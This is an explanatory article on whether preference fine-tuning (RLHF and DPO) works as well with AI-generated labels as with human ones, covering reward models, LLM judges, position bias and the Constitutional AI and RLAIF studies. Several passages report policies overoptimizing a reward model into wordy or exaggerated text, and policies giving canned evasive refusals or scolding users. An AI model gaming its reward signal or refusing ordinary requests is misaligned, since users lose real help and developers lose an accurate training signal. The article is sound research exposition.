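# Does preference fine-tuning work as well with AI feedback as with human feedback?

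## What is preference fine-tuning, and where can the preferences come from?

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model, in which developers adjust the model using judgements about which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Before this stage, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, then learns the form of a useful reply from worked examples. The best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), gained wide attention with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats it as one part of a longer sequence that now also includes reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Comparisons remain the main tool for qualities that no program can check, such as tone or helpfulness.

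The judgements in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) originally came from people. Another language model now often supplies them at a small fraction of the price, and the procedure is then called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). It isn't obvious whether the resulting model is as good as one trained on human judgements.

### One prompt, from example answers to a label

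*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example comparison from PRISM, a dataset of conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries had with 21 language models. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, replied "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political offices change hands, and advised checking a recent source. The user preferred GPT-4's answer.

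A model that has only been pre-trained would handle such a question badly, because it only continues text. When Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base an unfinished sentence about the US president in 2006, the output began with George W. Bush and moved on to plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) fixes this by training the model to imitate example answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three-stage process used to train OpenAI's InstructGPT models. Much later work follows this process. The SFT stage used about 13,000 prompts with example answers from hired contractors.

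Next, the SFT model writes two or more answers to each prompt, and a labeller picks the better one. Usually both answers come from the model being trained, which makes the data on-policy, but two different models wrote the South African pair. Contractors for Ouyang and colleagues ranked four to nine answers at a time, so each ranking produced 6 to 36 pairs. Some projects ask for finer grades. Early work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used an eight-point scale, but according to Lambert's chapter *Preference Data* in the same book, the researchers reduced those grades to better or worse before training.

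This leaves a preference pair, which consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ (w for "winner") and a rejected answer $y_l$ (l for "loser"). The pair doesn't record why one answer was preferred. GPT-4's answer about South Africa is correct, but it is also longer and more cautious, and the label fits each of these reasons equally well.

### From labels to a reward model to PPO

Turning such pairs into a training signal takes an assumption about how labels arise. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

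$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2}} = \sigma(s_1 - s_2), \qquad \text{where } s_i = r^*(x,y_i)$$

The left side is the probability that the labeller prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$, given the prompt $x$. The function $r^*$ gives the two answers scores $s_1$ and $s_2$, which nobody observes directly. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to both leaves it unchanged.

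A reward model is an attempt to recover those hidden scores from the labels. Developers usually take the SFT model, remove its output layer and put in its place one that produces a single number. They then adjust its parameters $\phi$ to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta)\big], \qquad \text{where } \Delta = r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)$$

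Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of preference pairs, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it, and $r_\phi$ is the reward model's score. Suppose the Ramaphosa answer scores 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.5 (invented numbers). The difference of 1.5 gives a probability of 0.82 that the labeller prefers the Ramaphosa answer, and a loss of 0.20. Had the labeller chosen the Zuma answer, the same scores would give a loss of 1.70, and training would raise the Zuma answer's score relative to the Ramaphosa answer's.

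Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models predict labellers' choices by splitting their contractors into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of contractors in the training groups 72.4 percent of the time and those of the left-out group 69.6 percent of the time. Contractors agreed with one another on 72.6 percent of comparisons, so the models predicted a contractor's choice roughly as well as another contractor's choice did.

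The reward model then supplies the signal for training the policy, which is the field's word for the model that writes the answers. The goal is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\, y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The policy $\pi_\theta$ has parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it writes answer $y$ to prompt $x$. In this formula only the prompts come from $\mathcal{D}$; the policy writes the answers. The reference $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the SFT model. The last term is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over answers that the policy writes. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they become more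 different. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the formula penalizes a given divergence.

Without the penalty, the policy would start to produce kinds of answers that were not in the reward model's training data, for which a high score is little evidence of quality. The score would then rise while real quality fell, which is called overoptimization. Liu and colleagues list its usual forms as repetitive, wordy or stylistically exaggerated text.

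An answer consists of discrete words, so gradients can't pass from the score back through the sampled text to the policy. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and another network, the value function, estimates what score to expect. PPO raises the probability of answers that beat the estimate, lowers the probability of those that fall short, and limits how much each update changes the policy. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on 31,000 prompts without human labels. The label on the South African pair can influence the policy only through the reward model.

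### DPO, which skips the reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to reach the same goal without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. They started from a known result: the KL-penalized objective has an exact solution. For any reward function $r$, the best policy is

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

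The formula multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. It then divides by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over every possible answer to $x$, so that the probabilities add up to one. There are too many possible answers to compute that sum, so the formula had been of little practical use.

The trick is to solve it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

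The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Both contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, so it cancels. Put what is left into the reward-model loss, with the policy in training in place of $\pi_r$, and the result is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \text{where } s_\theta(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

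The only new symbol is $s_\theta$, the score that the policy itself implies for an answer, which replaces the reward model's score. It equals $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability now and its probability when training began.

In the South African case both ratios equal one at the start, so the formula gives even odds and a loss of 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the Ramaphosa answer and halves that of the Zuma answer. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the modelled probability that the labeller prefers Ramaphosa rises only to 0.53. For it to reach 0.8, the probability of the Ramaphosa answer must grow about a million-fold relative to that of the Zuma answer. Raising the probability of each word in a hundred-word answer by 15 percent is enough, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its words.

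DPO also gives more weight to pairs that the policy's implied scores rank in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

RLHF and DPO differ greatly in practice. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that classic RLHF keeps four models in memory during training, while DPO keeps two. RLHF also keeps generating new answers, while standard DPO uses a fixed set. Xiao and colleagues judge DPO to be more sensitive to noisy labels, because RLHF's separate reward model tends to smooth out the noise. If they are right, changing the source of the labels could affect the two methods differently.

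### No symbol for the labeller

None of these formulas contains a term for who made the label. The labeller only decides which answer in a pair gets the subscript $w$, so both procedures run unchanged if a language model replaces the people. Rafailov and colleagues did something close to this in their first experiment, where the task was to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier, a program that rates how positive a text is, produced all the preference pairs. For summaries and dialogue, they used the same loss with human labels.

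The meaning of $r^*$ does change, because it stands for the hidden scores of whoever did the labelling. The mathematics doesn't require those scores to match what users want, even when the labellers are people. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to human values at large. Liu and colleagues similarly describe RLAIF as replacing a human probability of preferring one answer with an AI proxy for it.

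In one respect, a single AI labeller even suits the formula better than a group of people does. Bradley-Terry in its basic form assumes that all labels come from one shared mechanism, and forty contractors with different values and attention spans plainly violate that assumption. But a consistent labeller can still be inaccurate. One that always marks the longer answer as better satisfies the assumption well enough, yet it teaches the policy to write needlessly long answers. The formulas therefore ensure that the methods will run on AI labels, but only experiments can show whether the resulting models are as good as those trained on human labels.

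### Who supplies preferences in practice

Preferences traditionally come from paid annotators. Lambert describes an industry of vendors who recruit them, agree on long written instructions with the buyer, and deliver labels in weekly batches. Labeling mathematics and code requires people who can tell a correct solution from one that only looks correct, and buyers have to book that kind of work weeks ahead.

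Users supply preferences too, often without thinking of it as labelling. ChatGPT has at times shown two answers side by side and asked which is better, many products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and visitors to the public site Arena choose the better of two models' answers. Companies may train on this feedback or only use it to compare models, and outsiders mostly can't tell which.

An AI labeller receives the prompt, the two answers marked A and B, and an instruction about what counts as better. In early systems, researchers checked whether "A" or "B" was the more probable next word; now the model more often writes out some reasoning before choosing. The labeller can also score answers one at a time. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of AI feedback, consists of such scores, and developers make preference pairs by matching the top-rated answer with a randomly chosen lower-rated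 one.

Some preference pairs can be made without a human or AI judge. Lambert gives the example of a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence must start with the letter g. A model writes one poem with that condition in the prompt and one without it, and the poem that meets the condition becomes $y_w$.

The term RLAIF comes from Anthropic's 2022 paper on Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges answers against a written list of principles. After ChatGPT created wide demand for preference training, cheap AI labels opened it to groups that couldn't afford human ones. Lambert says that RLAIF is now a default method, but that the split between human and AI preference data behind the newest commercial models is unknown.

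### Teacher, labeller and evaluator

A language model can replace people in three roles in an experiment, and reports of "AI feedback" do not always distinguish them. The teacher writes the example answers for SFT. The AI labeller supplies the preferences used to train the policy. The evaluator compares the finished models, usually by win rate, the share of prompts on which it favours one model's answer over another's. People can also fill any of these roles, and the early experiments used various combinations of people and models.

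| Experiment | Example answers | Preference labels | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues: general instructions | Contractors | Contractors | Contractors, including some who had labelled no training data |
| Rafailov and colleagues: film reviews | Reviews from the site IMDb | Sentiment classifier | The same classifier |
| Rafailov and colleagues: summaries of forum posts | People | People | GPT-4, with a human check |
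| Rafailov and colleagues: dialogue | Preferred answers from the dataset, which a language model wrote | People | GPT-4 |

The film-review experiment used the same program as labeller and evaluator. This was harmless because the aim was to see how well DPO optimizes a known target. It becomes a problem when the target is quality, because a policy trained on GPT-4's labels and evaluated by GPT-4 scores well for matching GPT-4's preferences, regardless of what people would think of its answers. The teacher can also confuse the results. If a strong model writes the example answers, the policy may improve by imitating them, and researchers who don't compare carefully would attribute that gain to the preferences.

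### Three things "still works" can mean

The weakest claim is that the trained policy is better than the SFT model it started from. With human labels, it clearly is. The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model beat the SFT model of the same size in 73.4 percent of comparisons, and contractors who had produced no training data ranked the models much as those who had. The gain is sometimes smaller. In the summary task of Rafailov and colleagues, human judges still chose the SFT model's text over PPO's 43 percent of the time. To make the same claim for AI labels, a researcher needs the SFT model, the trained policy and a trustworthy evaluator, but not a model trained on human labels.

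A stronger claim is parity, meaning that a policy trained on AI labels is as good as one trained on human labels. A policy can improve a good deal on the SFT model it started from and still fall short of parity. Testing for parity takes two training runs with the same starting model, prompts and candidate answers, where only the labels differ. Neither Ouyang and colleagues nor Rafailov and colleagues made this comparison.

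The remaining claim is that methods rank the same way with either kind of label, so if DPO beats PPO on human labels, it should also beat PPO on AI labels. This matters because many teams without a budget for human data start with AI feedback, and a ranking that holds only for AI labels would mislead anyone who later paid for human ones. Rafailov and colleagues found DPO ahead with both sources. On film reviews, with labels from a classifier, it earned more reward than PPO at every level of drift from the reference model. On summaries, with human labels, it beat the human-written reference summaries 61 percent of the time, against 57 percent for PPO. These results are encouraging but fall well short of a test of the claim, because the task and model size changed along with the labeller.

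The choice of evaluator, and the wording of its instructions, can also change which method ranks higher. When Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO's summaries with PPO's best, human judges preferred DPO's 58 percent of the time. GPT-4 preferred DPO's 54 percent of the time when the instruction asked for a concise summary, but only 47 percent, putting PPO ahead, when it asked only which summary covered the important points better.

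## How closely do AI preference labels match human ones?

The quickest way to check an AI labeller is to have it label pairs of answers that people have already compared, then calculate how often its labels match theirs. This agreement rate doesn't measure the policy trained on the labels, but it can be calculated without any training, and a very low rate would be an early warning.

An agreement rate of 100 percent isn't a sensible target, because when two people choose different answers, no labeller can match both. The InstructGPT contractors disagreed with each other on more than a quarter of comparisons.

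### The human ceiling

Suppose that a share $p$ of people, at least half, prefer answer A to answer B. Two people picked at random agree if both choose A or both choose B:

$$P(\text{two people agree}) = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

If 90 percent of people prefer the same response in a pair, two random people agree 82 percent of the time. A labeller that always picks the majority's answer agrees with a random person 90 percent of the time, and no labeller can do better on that pair. An AI labeller can therefore match people more often than they match each other without being a better judge, as long as it stays near the majority view and lacks the quirks of individuals. If only 60 percent prefer the same response, two people agree 52 percent of the time, and even the ideal labeller reaches only 60 percent, 10 points better than a coin flip.

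### GPT-4 as a judge in 2023

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) measured all of these rates. Six models answered MT-bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions on subjects from roleplay to coding. GPT-4 compared the answers, as did 58 people, mostly graduate students, who cast about 3,000 votes. The first-turn results were as follows.

| | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | A person and the human majority | Chance |
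|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ties excluded | 85% | 81% | 90% | 50% |
| Ties counted | 66% | 63% | 81% | 33% |

Zheng and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 matched people as well as people match each other. That is true of both rows, but they treat the majority column as the upper limit, and there the rows differ. With ties excluded, GPT-4 is 5 points below the limit. With ties counted, it is 15 points below. (The limit is probably a bit generous, since each person's own vote is part of the majority.)

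The well-known figure of 85 percent agreement between GPT-4 and people excludes ties, which made up more than a third of the votes. A vote counted as a tie if the person or GPT-4 saw no clear winner, or if GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped, so the figure describes the easier pairs. Agreement rose from about 70 percent when the two models were closely matched to nearly 100 percent when they were very unequal. Preference training often uses two answers from the same policy, so the lower end of that range is probably the better guide to the quality of training labels.

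When a person's vote differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed them GPT-4's explanation. People called it reasonable in 75 percent of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34 percent. Some of those willing to change had presumably missed something GPT-4 caught, but a fluent explanation can also persuade people of a wrong verdict, and the experiment doesn't show how often each happened.

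These rates were measured on models from 2023, so they aren't good estimates for the labellers of 2026. They also depend heavily on the test set. In *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for AI judges, the later model GPT-4o scored from about 51 to 75 out of 100 on different parts of the test. A more capable labeller should make fewer mistakes on questions that have a right answer, but when people want different things, their disagreement still limits how often any labeller can match them.

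### The order of the answers

The order in which an AI labeller reads two answers can change its verdict. To measure this, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and showed both answers to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65 percent of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46 percent and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, in 24 percent. Claude-v1 favoured whichever answer came first in 75 percent of cases. When comparing two guides to business etiquette in Japan, GPT-4 rated whichever came first as more detailed.

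This was a hard test because the paired answers were very similar. When GPT-4 compared GPT-3.5 with LLaMA-13B, a much weaker model, it gave the same verdict in both orders 98.8 percent of the time. GPT-4 was consistent on 86 percent of mathematics and coding questions, but on only 42 percent of writing questions and 36 percent of humanities questions. Order therefore had the most influence on open-ended questions, where preference labels are most needed.

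One remedy for position bias is to randomize the order of the two answers. Some labels will still be wrong, but the errors no longer favour any particular kind of answer, so the bias becomes label noise. A stricter remedy, used by Zheng and colleagues, is to label every pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdict changes.

If the labeller gives probabilities, averaging them over the two orders loses less information than the stricter rule, which records a tie when the verdict changes. Suppose the labeller gives answer A a probability of 0.80 of being better when A comes first and 0.45 when A comes second (invented numbers). The stricter rule records a tie, but the average is 0.625, which keeps a mild preference for A. If a labeller gives 0.70 to whichever answer comes first, the average is 0.50, which correctly indicates no preference. Both methods double the number of queries.

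More consistent labels don't necessarily match human ones better. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency from 65 to 77.5 percent, but its agreement with people stayed about the same.

### Ratings against rankings

The form of the question can matter as much as the order of the answers. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected labels in two formats. In one, the labeller rated a single answer from 1 to 7. In the other, called ranking, the labeller chose the better of two answers or declared them equal. Alpaca-7B, a small SFT model, wrote five answers to each of about 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5 rated 24,600 answers and compared 46,500 pairs, each in both orders. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, labelled a subset of 500 pairs, with four people per item.

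Bansal and colleagues measured agreement on the comparisons by taking the majority verdict of three workers as the correct label. A fourth worker scored 62.7 percent against it and GPT-3.5 scored 60.5 percent. These near-equal scores are weak evidence that GPT-3.5 could tell good answers from bad ones as well as a person could, because the scoring rule gave half a point when either the labeller or the majority, but not both, called a tie. The majority called a tie on 30.9 percent of pairs, so a labeller that called every pair a tie would have scored about 65 percent, more than either the fourth worker or GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 called ties on 47.1 percent of its pairs.

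The researchers then turned the ratings into preferences, so that an answer rated 5 beats one rated 4, and checked them against the direct comparisons of the same pairs.

| Ratings and comparisons | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie in one format, a winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Bansal and colleagues report that ratings and direct comparisons of the same answers contradict each other in about 60 percent of cases. Most of those cases involve a tie, which is a milder conflict, since two answers can both deserve a 5 while one is slightly better. But among pairs where both formats produced a winner, the winners were opposite 34 percent of the time for people and 38 percent for GPT-3.5. Different workers did the rating and the comparing, so part of the human figure may be ordinary disagreement between people.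 That can't explain the GPT-3.5 figure, because one model did both jobs.

The workers' explanations suggest that comparing answers draws attention to different qualities than rating them one at a time. In one case, workers who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those who rated each answer separately marked the denser one down for not following the instructions.

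Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. They used these models for best-of-n sampling rather than PPO or DPO. Alpaca-7B wrote 64 answers to each new instruction, and the reward model picked the one with the highest score. People compared the results with answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, on 553 instructions. Alpaca's unselected answers won 33.9 percent of the time, compared with 39.2 percent for answers selected with the ratings model and 45.1 percent for those selected with the comparisons model.

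When people instead rated each answer on its own, the comparisons model lost its six-point lead. It improved on the unselected answers by 4.3 points, against 5.0 for the ratings model. That 0.7-point gap is small enough to be chance, so the evidence that the lead disappeared is stronger than the evidence that the order reversed. The pattern was similar with GPT-3.5 as the evaluator. Each evaluation gave the higher score to the model trained on labels of the same format. Datasets such as UltraFeedback, which convert scores into pairs, will therefore contain different preferences from datasets of direct comparisons, even if the same model supplied both.

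### Equal agreement, different errors

An agreement rate measures how often an AI labeller matches people, but not whether its errors favour one kind of answer. For example, people might choose the more confident answer in 500 of 1,000 pairs, and two AI labellers might each match the human label on 850 pairs, an agreement rate of 85 percent. The first labeller's 150 errors are split evenly between pairs where people chose the confident answer and pairs where they chose the cautious one, so it also chooses the confident answer 500 times. The second labeller's errors are all on pairs where people chose the cautious answer, so it chooses the confident one 650 times. Only the second set of labels could train a reward model to score answers higher for sounding confident.

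Real labellers make errors that cluster on certain kinds of question, which an overall agreement rate of 85 percent does not show. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, in both orders, and in 14 of 20 cases it accepted a wrong answer as correct. It could solve some of these problems itself. For example, when asked directly for the total price of books bought for $100, $90 and $90, it answered $280, but when judging an answer of $295, it listed the same three amounts, added them up to $295 and declared the answer correct. When the researchers had GPT-4 solve each problem first and then put its solution in the judging prompt, the failures fell to 3 in 20.

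Different AI labellers may also make the same errors. On 3,000 votes from the public site Chatbot Arena, with ties excluded, GPT-4 matched the visitors' choices 87 percent of the time and Claude-v1 84 percent. If their disagreements with the visitors had been independent, the two models would have agreed with each other about 75 percent of the time, but they agreed 95 percent of the time. Some of these shared disagreements must come from visitors who voted against the general view, since each such vote counts against both models. The rest could come from a bias common to both models, which a majority vote of several AI labellers would not remove.

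### Errors on the human side

Agreement rates count the human label as correct. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested this assumption. They had one group of online workers mark 900 model outputs and reference texts for ten kinds of error, such as irrelevance, repetition and false statements, while another group gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5. They estimated that refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors and misstatements of what the prompt had said lowered it much less.

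The workers also missed most of the factual errors. In a second experiment, hidden instructions made the models write in a cautious or assertive tone, and the researchers checked a sample of the answers themselves.

| Tone of the answer | Factual errors found by workers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.3% of answers | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

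The researchers found the most errors in the assertive answers, where the workers found the fewest. The workers had been told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, so they probably missed errors because they didn't try hard enough or trusted confident prose too much. Hosking and colleagues knew what they were looking for and concede that their own labels aren't strictly unbiased, but it would take a very large bias to explain the gap between the workers' 2.2 percent and their own 24.6 percent.

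Overall scores also rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68). People may reward a confident tone, or better answers may simply sound more confident. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models with equal quality scores. They call this finding preliminary because the models differed in many ways besides RLHF.

These results make any agreement rate harder to interpret. If workers miss an error in a confidently written answer, an AI labeller that catches it will agree with them less often than one that is also misled by the confident writing. For factual claims, agreement with people who have checked the facts is a better test.

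### Whose preferences count when people disagree

Two annotators may both read carefully and still disagree because they want different things from a reply about religion or grief. The basic Bradley-Terry model can't represent this because it uses a single set of hidden scores for all annotators. Liu and colleagues describe a common extension that multiplies the difference between two scores by a reliability number for each annotator. This accounts for careless annotators but not for differences in what people care about, so researchers have begun to build reward models specific to a person or group. Liu and colleagues argue that researchers should first decide whether to estimate an average preference, a subgroup's preference, each user's preference, or some compromise that is robust across them.

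An AI labeller can agree with people as often as possible and still lose information about how much they disagree with each other. Suppose people split 60 to 40 on a certain kind of pair. A reward model trained on their labels learns a score difference of $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.4. A 90 to 10 split gives 2.2, so the score difference reflects how strong the shared preference is. If an AI labeller instead picks the majority's answer every time, its labels are unanimous and omit the 40 percent who disagreed. Training then keeps pushing the scores apart with no natural stopping point. Averaged probabilities could preserve the split, but only if the labeller's 0.6 corresponds to 60 percent of people.

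Whether that loss matters depends on why people were asked to label. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. In the role called extension, annotators apply the designers' own judgement to cases that the designers have no time to decide. Their labels should then be tested against labels written by the designers, who may overrule an annotator freely, and disagreement between annotators is noise. An AI labeller with written instructions seems well suited to this job. The MT-bench data offer slight support. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with the researchers who had written its judging prompt on 92 percent of first-turn votes and 88 percent of second-turn votes, and with the other labellers on 85 percent in each turn.

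Annotators' judgments can also serve as evidence. If the question is whether a statement is true, the annotators should have relevant knowledge. Agreement between them is then a reasonable sign that they are right, although the workers who trusted assertive answers show that a group can agree on a mistake. If the question is what a community finds offensive, the labels should capture the range of opinion, so high agreement is the wrong goal. Coyne recommends reporting the percentage who said yes as well as the majority verdict.

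In the last role, authority, annotators act like a small legislature. Their choices bind the designers because they are a representative sample of the public, not because they are likely to be correct. Coyne writes about human annotators, but his criterion implies that no agreement rate could qualify an AI for this role, since a model that predicted the public's votes perfectly would still not be a member of the public. He advises developers to split annotation into separate questions and choose a role for each. An AI labeller might then apply a company's style rules, while experts check medical claims and a representative panel decides how to weigh helpfulness against harm.

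## Does RLHF still work when an AI supplies the labels?

The best-known early attempt to train a policy on AI preference labels replaced only some of the human labels. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic set out to train an assistant to refuse harmful requests and explain why, without using any human labels about harm. They kept the human labels about helpfulness.

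### Constitutional AI

The method has a supervised stage and a reinforcement learning stage. It begins with a model trained with human labels only to be helpful, so it complied with most harmful requests. The researchers gave it about 183,000 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. After each answer, they asked the model to critique it using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, and then to revise it. In the paper's example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi. The model first recommends an app, then notes in its critique that this invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal, and advises against it in the revision. The model critiqued and revised its answer four times per prompt. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh pre-trained model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

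The second stage is RLHF with an AI supplying some of the labels. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. The researchers gave both answers and one of the principles to a separate pre-trained model, the AI labeller, and recorded the probability it assigned to each answer. This produced 182,831 AI-labelled pairs about harmlessness. They added 135,296 human-labelled pairs about helpfulness, trained one reward model on the whole set, and used it for reinforcement learning.

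Using the labeller's probabilities as labels worked much better than rounding them to 0 or 100 percent. When the labeller reasoned in writing first, it nearly always committed to one answer, so its probabilities were close to 0 or 100 percent, and policies trained on them gave extreme answers. Bai and colleagues got better behaviour by clamping those probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent.

Crowdworkers evaluated the policies by conversing with two models at once and choosing the better reply at each turn. About 10,300 comparisons on helpfulness and 8,100 on harmlessness were converted into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. At a given level of helpfulness, policies trained with AI harm labels were more harmless than policies trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. They were also almost never evasive, whereas the policies trained on human labels often met sensitive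 questions with a canned refusal. However, over-trained policies scolded the user or ended most answers to harmful prompts with stock reassurance that the user was "valid, valued, and cared for".

The comparison with human labels doesn't isolate the effect of the labeller, because other things changed too. The policy with AI harm labels started from the model fine-tuned on revisions, while the policy with human labels started from a plain pre-trained model. The crowdworkers who made Anthropic's older harm labels had also often rewarded evasive answers, but for the new evaluation Anthropic told a different pool of workers to choose the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The human-label policy was therefore judged by a rule that its own labellers hadn't followed, and Bai and colleagues think this probably lowered its score. The scores fit that explanation, since the policy's harmlessness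 rating under the new instructions fell late in training even as a separate model that scored absolute harmfulness rated it less and less harmful.

The experiment does support an improvement over the starting point. After reinforcement learning, the policy was significantly more harmless than the fine-tuned model it started from, and all of its harm labels came from an AI.

### The same pairs with two sets of labels

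In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (first released in 2023, published at ICML in 2024), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google took pairs of answers that people had already labelled, had a language model label the same pairs, and trained policies on each set of labels. They did this for three tasks. For summaries of Reddit posts, they used 92,000 pairs from OpenAI. For helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue, they used Anthropic's crowdworker data (HH-RLHF), with over 40,000 training pairs for each.

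The AI labeller was PaLM 2 L, the large version of a Google model that had learned to follow instructions but had not gone through reinforcement learning. For summaries, its prompt defined coherence, accuracy and coverage at some length and asked for an explanation of which summary was better. The researchers then read off the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next word, repeated the process with the summaries in the opposite order, and averaged. If $p$ is the resulting probability that answer $y_1$ is better, the reward model's loss on that pair is

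$$-\,p\log\sigma(\Delta)\;-\;(1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta), \qquad \text{where } \Delta = r_\phi(x,y_1)-r_\phi(x,y_2)$$

This is the ordinary reward-model loss when $p$ is 1. If $p$ is closer to one half, the preference in the labels is weak, and the reward model learns a similarly weak preference.

All the reward models and policies were versions of PaLM 2 XS, the smallest model in the experiment. Lee and colleagues used an adapted form of REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, instead of PPO. Like PPO, their version compares each answer's score with a value network's estimate. They kept the usual KL penalty.

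In the final evaluation, three people rated each item by ranking the answers from several policies, without ties. The percentages below are win rates. The "equal length" columns show the estimated win rate if both answers had been equally long.

| | Summaries | Summaries, equal length | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels against SFT | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
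| Human labels against SFT | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

The length-adjusted estimates come from a curve that predicts the winner from the ratio of the two outputs' lengths, evaluated where the lengths are equal. The adjustment matters most for summaries, where the SFT model averaged 132 characters and the trained policies averaged 164 (AI labels) and 161 (human labels). It removes more than half of the trained policies' lead over the SFT model. Lee and colleagues call the method imperfect because it depends on the curve being right, and suggest that training all the policies to write at similar lengths would be a better control.

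Even with the correction, training with AI labels clearly improved on the SFT model on both tasks. This is good evidence for the most modest claim about AI feedback, that it improves a model.

### How strong is the evidence for parity?

Lee and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between policies trained on AI labels and those trained on human labels for summaries or helpful dialogue, and their abstract calls RLAIF comparable to RLHF. But a non-significant result can mean either that the two policies are equally good or that the test was too small to detect a difference.

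The number of ratings behind each win rate has to be estimated. The paper gives a total of about 2,000 rated items across all the evaluations, and its p-value of 0.07 for the gap between win rates of 71 and 68 percent implies about 1,500 ratings for each. If those ratings were independent, a measured 50 percent would be compatible with a true rate between 47.5 and 52.5 percent. But three people rated each item, so the ratings weren't fully independent, and in the worst case the range widens to about 46 to 54 percent. A proper test of parity sets a margin in advance, say five points either side of 50, and checks that the whole range lies inside it. On these rough numbers, the 50 percent for summaries just passes and the length-corrected 47 percent doesn't. A large disadvantage for AI labels is unlikely, but a small one could easily have gone unnoticed.

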